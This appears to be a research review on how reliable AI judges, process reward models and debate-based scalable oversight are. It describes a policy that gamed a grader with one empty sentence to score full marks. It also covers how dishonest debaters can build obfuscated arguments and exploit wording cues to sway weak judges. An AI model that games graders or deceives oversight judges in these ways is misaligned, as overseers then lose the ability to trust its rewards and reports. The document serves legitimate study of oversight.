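Emotional tone and citations affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. In the test of tone, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The effect was most striking in typed decision models, which give a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less than ordinary language models. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone.

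Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so these results don't show that the models preferred false answers. An angry or tearful rewrite may well make an explanation less clear, and a model could then reasonably prefer the other answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that some rewrites swayed almost every language model and others almost none, as one would expect if some damaged the explanation more than others. The citations were also invented, so a judge may have been right to distrust them.

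Tests that leave the answers untouched avoid this problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked people to rate answers with and without a note, such as a claim that most people preferred the answer. The notes had practically no effect on people's ratings of accuracy, logic or completeness. They did change AI judges' scores, and a loss of clarity in the answers can't explain that change.

A judge that reacts to tone can still react to bad reasoning. The typical decision model lowered the probability it gave the better answer by 0.83 on average when that answer's reasoning was deliberately broken.

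### Process reward models

Process reward models should be the judges least affected by wording, because they are meant to check a solution step by step. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two families of open models for mathematics. Skywork's models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. Qwen's model checks for the first mistake, so a solution gets the score of its worst step.

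The researchers had GPT-4o edit thousands of solutions or their questions. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made the solution fit the question less well or added an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
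| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a baseless assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the wording test easily. For the great majority of solutions, rephrasing or changing the length moved the score by less than 0.1.

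They responded much less consistently to damaged logic. Qwen's model penalised many of the baseless assumptions heavily but failed to penalise a substantial share, while Skywork's penalised them only mildly on average. It is unclear which model better detects when an unrelated question has been swapped in. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the swap and that Qwen largely fails to, but Qwen's scores fell more on average.

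Small drops in score aren't always failures, either. A solution that already had a low score couldn't lose much, and a baseless assumption that no later step uses does little harm. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models are "fluency detectors" and not "reasoning verifiers". That conclusion seems too strong for a model whose score falls by 0.85 when the numbers don't match the question and by 0.01 when only the phrasing changes.

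### Training against the score

The researchers then used the scores as the only reward for training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They did this once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the grader and once with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model.

With Skywork's grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 3% or 4%. With Qwen's, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so a grader that looks for mistakes has none to penalize.

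The model trained on Skywork's scores wrote long, elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its gain was style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems from the 2025 competition while keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

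Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may come from features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the number of steps or the amount of algebra. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the model still got almost nothing right. The 43% is also uncertain, because the published comparison has no rephrased version of the solutions from before training. Rephrasing might lower this grader's score for any solution, which would account for some of the drop.

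### Why the rewording test was no protection

The rewording test measures how a grader's scores change on average when someone edits ordinary solutions without regard to the score. The training run reinforces the highest-scoring of many attempted solutions, so rare cases where wording raises the score matter far more there than the average effect.

Suppose that rewording a solution changes its score by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (Skywork 7B's figures for rephrasing), and that the changes follow a bell curve. A random rewording would then usually change the score very little, but the best of 100 rewordings would raise it by about 0.10. If training could repeat this five times and the gains added up, a score of 0.2 would become about 0.7, with no change to the mathematics. Real gains wouldn't add up so neatly, but a grader whose scores barely change under random rewording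 can still be sensitive enough to style for training to exploit.

Training against a grader can also produce kinds of text that the test didn't cover. The rewording test used only real attempts to solve the problem, and rephrasing one of those would never produce a single empty sentence. The test therefore could not have revealed that Qwen's grader gives such a sentence full marks. The same Qwen model passed the rewording test and then failed in training, so its two results can be compared directly. The comparison is looser for Skywork, because the researchers tested rewording on the 7-billion-parameter version and trained against the smaller one.

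A test with damaged reasoning would have been a better warning, since both graders had accepted some of it. But even a grader that caught every planted error might have accepted the empty sentence, which has no reasoning to damage. Catching such a sentence would require checking whether a solution makes progress on the problem, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one.

These results come from small open models tested only on mathematics. Each grader was used in one training run, on a single year's competition problems, and the model being trained was so weak that it might have struggled to improve even with a perfect grader. A stronger model could find honest ways to raise its score, or better tricks. The experiments also rewarded only the grader's score, whereas developers can reward right answers as well. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two. They also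 recommend a trial training run before relying on a process reward model, because the collapse to a single sentence appeared in fewer than 100 steps.

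## Judging debates and long arguments between AI systems

Qwen's grader gave full marks to a solution with no content, partly because nobody was there to object. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to object. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. The winner gets the reward during training, so if lies are harder to defend than to refute, the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

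This depends on what the judge responds to. A judge who favours long speeches or a confident tone will train debaters on either side to give long, confident speeches.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Debate's early successes came from reading tests. In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, the debaters quoted passages from a story that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence from the hidden text. Another 2024 study used mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains.

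Elasky and colleagues repeated this harder test with newer models. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. In the debate version, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from coloured grids. A program can check the answers to all of them.

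The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 (from 0 to 100, averaged over right and wrong solutions). The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
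| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains could be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The other two critics were no better than the unaided judge at this, and their judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

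Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the three successful pairs and brought no overall improvement. One objection that the judge could check, such as an input on which the program fails, was enough. This kind of marker is hard to fake because a correct program has no failing input.

However, neither debater was rewarded for persuading the judge, and the critic could give its own assessment. The results therefore don't show how a weak judge would cope with a debater trained to deceive it.

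Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two expert models start with different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. In each of up to five turns they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each may switch to the other's answer. The researchers compared this with debate on 620 cases, using two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as judges:

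| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Each expert's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Debate between the experts | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Exactly one expert was right in each case, so choosing between their answers at random would score 50%, slightly better than debate. Always choosing the answer of the stronger expert in each pair would score 64.6%, better than disagreement resolution.

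The judge had little to decide in the new method. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. This is a problem when the experts agree on a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, judges were about 38% accurate under the new method, compared with 57% when they read the experts' separate arguments. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than their method.

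### Rhetoric and human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far rhetoric sways people, using four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, each in three speeches. Participants read only the debate.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical tactic in its later speeches. The tactics were padding, jargon, fallacies such as straw men, and anchoring (tying later arguments to the facts that side presented first). The side accusing the culprit used the tactic in half of these versions, and the other side used it in the rest. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and got a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit.

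The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was clearly different from zero. Jargon came closest to changing only the wording, since padding added a reason, anchoring rearranged information and fallacies damaged the reasoning. The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8. This is good evidence that rhetoric as a whole sways people, but only weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

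Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and rewrote it if it moved none of them towards the manipulated side or any of them away from it. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of arbitrary jargon or padding. But training also reinforces whatever persuades the judge, so the selection makes the experiment a better model of what could go wrong.

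The published counts imply that people identified the culprit about 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was much the same in the plain debates, so the tactics don't explain the low accuracy. The task was hard because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most often suspected.

People were right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%), and Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But they kept the order fixed within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and differences in difficulty could explain the gap.

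After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. 55% said yes in the manipulated debates, and 49% said yes in the plain ones. As detectors of manipulation, they had an AUROC of about 0.53. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the side using the tactic was right half the time, so noticing its jargon didn't help participants work out who took the necklace.

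People who rated themselves as more familiar with the bias used as a tactic in their debate were also just as likely to side with the debater using it. The odds ratio was 1.00 for each step on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.14. Because people rated their own familiarity, proper training might still help.

Attention to evidence looks more promising. Participants whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who didn't. Many of those 16 had focused on a colonel's large pockets. But some of the gap may exist because people who had already chosen the culprit would be likely to mention the key physical clue, a set of heel marks that pointed to the culprit.

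### AI judges on speeches and long debates

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with people on single speeches. In the study, 23 models scored 631 opening speeches averaging 614 words. For each speech, 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 whether it was a good opening speech for its topic.

The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by older programs. Qwen-72B's average score for speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, was about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Five of the best judges also scored speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters. The human ratings cover style, structure and persuasiveness as well as the quality of the reasons, so agreement with them isn't evidence that a judge detects flaws.

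Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models, all now old, to rank a debate's arguments by strength from a numbered list. They used a different standard, a reference ranking that a formula computed from a map of which arguments support or attack which others. Support raises an argument's score and an attack lowers it, and strong attackers lower it more than weak ones.

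With simple instructions, the models' rankings of debates from an online encyclopedia had an average rank correlation of 0.11 with the formula's. Giving the models three worked examples with reasoning raised it to 0.46. The models did worse on longer debates. For the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with the same kind of examples, the correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for one with 39, and 0.28 for one with 33.

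With simple instructions, the correlation also varied with the length of individual arguments. It was 0.42 among the shortest quarter, 0.11 in the third quarter and 0.24 among the longest. With worked examples and reasoning, it stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 in all four quarters. These correlations measure how well the models ranked arguments within each length group, not whether they preferred long or short ones.

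The formula gives every argument the same starting weight and ignores the text, so it doesn't measure soundness. An absurd argument that nobody attacked would keep its full starting score. A model that marked it down for being absurd would agree less with the reference ranking, so some of the models' "errors" may have been good judgement.

Researchers can check a judge's consistency without a reference ranking. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare similar answers twice, swapping the order the second time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were also inconsistent, on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

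### One flaw in a hundred steps

Lexical detectors work worst on long arguments, even though they might seem useful to a judge there because fatigue doesn't affect them.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is flawed. A detector flags 60% of flawed steps and 10% of sound ones. On average it raises 0.6 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 9.9} \approx 6\%$$

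The detector is the same for an argument of any length. What changes is the number of sound steps that can set it off:

| Steps, one of them flawed | Correct flags | Chance that an entirely sound argument of this length gets no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | practically zero |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent. Rejecting any argument with a flagged step would be tolerable for five-step arguments, but it would reject practically every 100-step argument, sound or not. For half of the flags to be correct at 100 steps, the detector could flag only about 0.6% of sound steps.

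Even the 10% figure is optimistic. The five-word rule for chains of thought flagged 61% of wrong answers on Omni-MATH and 31% of right ones. If a detector flagged flawed and sound steps at those rates, only about 2% of its flags in the 100-step argument would be correct.

Averaging a detector's scores over the whole text avoids counting flags but dilutes the effect of a single flaw. Suppose a detector scores each step from 0 to 1. Sound steps average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the flawed step typically scores 0.20. In a ten-step argument, the flaw lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.74, and a sound argument will outscore a flawed one about 91% of the time. In a 100-step argument, the average drops only to 0.794. This is less than the random variation between sound arguments, so the sound argument scores higher only about 66% of the time. At that length, a writing style that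 lowers every step's score by 0.01 would reduce the average more than a fatal mistake would.

Using the lowest step score instead, as Qwen's process reward model does, prevents the dilution. But then a single false alarm can give a sound argument a low score, and false alarms are more likely in longer arguments.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even human debaters often fail to point out the flawed step in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates they ran between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

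Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A test can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which one without finding a factor, and that is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look different. In the physics debates, however, they saw no way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

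The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. It can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. It asserts the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument will almost certainly end up containing some false claims, but each will look as plausible as the claims around it.

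An honest debater who can't locate the flaw in a long dishonest argument can only reply that there is probably a mistake somewhere. If the debate proceeds by repeatedly choosing which half of the argument to examine, it takes seven choices to get from 128 steps to one. A debater who has to guess each time has a 1 in 128 chance of ending at the flaw. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long honest argument. Checking a single step is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step in the honest one is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

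This is especially bad for lexical detectors, because most of them look for signs of the author's doubt. Dennett's "surely" test works when an author senses that readers might reject a premise. "Guess" and "stuck" in a chain of thought are useful if the model has detected an error. If authors don't know which step is flawed, they have no reason to word it differently. The detector then flags the flawed step as often as any other, 10% of the time in the example above, and only 1% of its flags are correct, the same as if it picked steps at random.

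Hedges are also too coarse for these debates. In one pair of honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement over any of the final steps was between about 100% and 96%, and "almost certainly" could describe both debaters' views. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a theoretical reply five years later. One debater, the prover, still splits a problem into subproblems and claims an answer to each. The other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each answer is right instead of having to find the false one. If no feasible method can tell the false answer from the true ones, probabilities that treat them alike are good enough. The protocol then rewards the debaters in every round, so an honest estimator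 doesn't lose just because it can't find the flaw.

The guarantee holds only if the conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. This excludes some of the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which one wrong step out of many invalidates the conclusion. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well real models or human judges would follow the protocol.

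### Locating the errors

To test whether a detector notices flaws in long arguments, researchers need to know where the flaws are, but most debate experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2025) point out that a judge could reject a bad solution for the wrong reason and still count as correct. They built five datasets in which experts checked the solutions or arguments and identified the errors.

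One of the datasets, CELS, has 452 arguments by language models on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counts as flawed if both reviewers found a serious problem, and as ambiguous if only one did:

| Subject | Share flawed | Share ambiguous | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 57% | 16% | 1,938 |
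| Contract law | 39% | 17% | 268 |
| Evidence law | 36% | 23% | 254 |
| Surgery | 25% | 20% | 2,383 |

With these labels, researchers could check whether a lexical detector's flags fall on the flawed sentences, but they would have to adjust for the base rate of flaws. A quarter of the surgery sentences are flawed. If a detector flagged 60% of those and 10% of the rest, 67% of its flags would be correct. At the same rates, only 6% would be correct in the 100-step argument. A detector could therefore do well on CELS and still be nearly useless on a careful proof with one mistake.

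Another dataset, GPQA Diamond Plus, is closer to the hard case. It has step-by-step solutions to 191 difficult science questions, and deceptive solutions that argue for a wrong answer. Experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, and recorded the step with the first error. Comparing sound and flawed solutions to the same question removes the differences in topic that probably helped the five-word rule.

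A word-based detector trained on this dataset could still learn to associate human editing with bad reasoning. GPT-4 drafted both the correct and the flawed solutions, but experts changed 165 of the flawed drafts and only 45 of the correct ones. A fair test would need equal editing of both kinds of solution, or a detector whose word list the researchers had fixed in advance.

The programming dataset shows why a right verdict is a poor substitute for this kind of label. It has arguments about whether 648 programs work, and for 323 of those programs, the experts found problems in the argument that reached the right conclusion. Researchers who judged arguments by their verdicts would count all of those arguments as sound.

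Labels like these take experts a long time to produce. For a medical dataset, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each of 319 questions, and their answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician gave the official answer.

### Research proposals

Some arguments can't have this sort of answer key yet, because nobody knows how the work they propose will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

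Human researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August test, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

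These models do well on other tests, and they could read every word. They may have done poorly here because one model wrote all the proposals, so the better ones probably didn't sound much more fluent or professional than the others. The judge had to decide whether the research would be worthwhile. Even the human labels are only opinions about that, since they aren't based on carrying out the projects.

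*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of this kind, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. Its labels are the reviewers' soundness scores, which are closer to a measure of flaws than an overall preference is, although the reviewers had read the full papers and the judges have only the proposals.

### Pointing, sorting and deciding

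A judge could use lexical flags to decide where to look. In the 100-step example, the detector flags an average of 10.5 steps, and the flawed step is among them 60% of the time. A judge who read the same number of steps at random would find it about 10.5% of the time. About 94% of the flags are wrong, but they can still save a lot of reading if the judge checks each one.

The judge may skip the unflagged steps, which contain the flaw 40% of the time, or nearly always if the argument is obfuscated. The judge may also treat a flag as a verdict, as the weaker judges did with their critics. A flag worded "check this claim" is safer than one worded "this side uses jargon", because participants in the detective study who spotted the manipulated side distrusted it whether or not it was right.

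Using flags to choose which arguments to review works much better for short arguments than for long ones. With five steps, 74% of arguments with one flawed step get at least one flag, compared with 41% of sound ones. With 100 steps, an argument with one flaw gets an average of 10.5 flags and a sound one gets 10.0, while the count typically varies by about three. Suppose 200 of 1,000 such arguments are flawed and a team has time to review 200. Reviewing those with the most flags would find about 48 of the flawed ones, compared with 40 if the team chose at random. The team would do better to flag arguments based on a critic's specific objections, and with either method should also review some at random to find what the flags miss.

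Using the flags to pick the winner of a debate is the worst of these uses. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have to say, "I think one of these steps is probably wrong, but I don't know which." The opponent can call every step certain. If confident wording raised the score, the opponent would have an advantage, as they would with the AI judges that mark down hedged answers. If certainty words lowered the score instead, the opponent could replace them with hedges without changing the argument. Training would reinforce that change, because debaters are rewarded according to the judge's decision.
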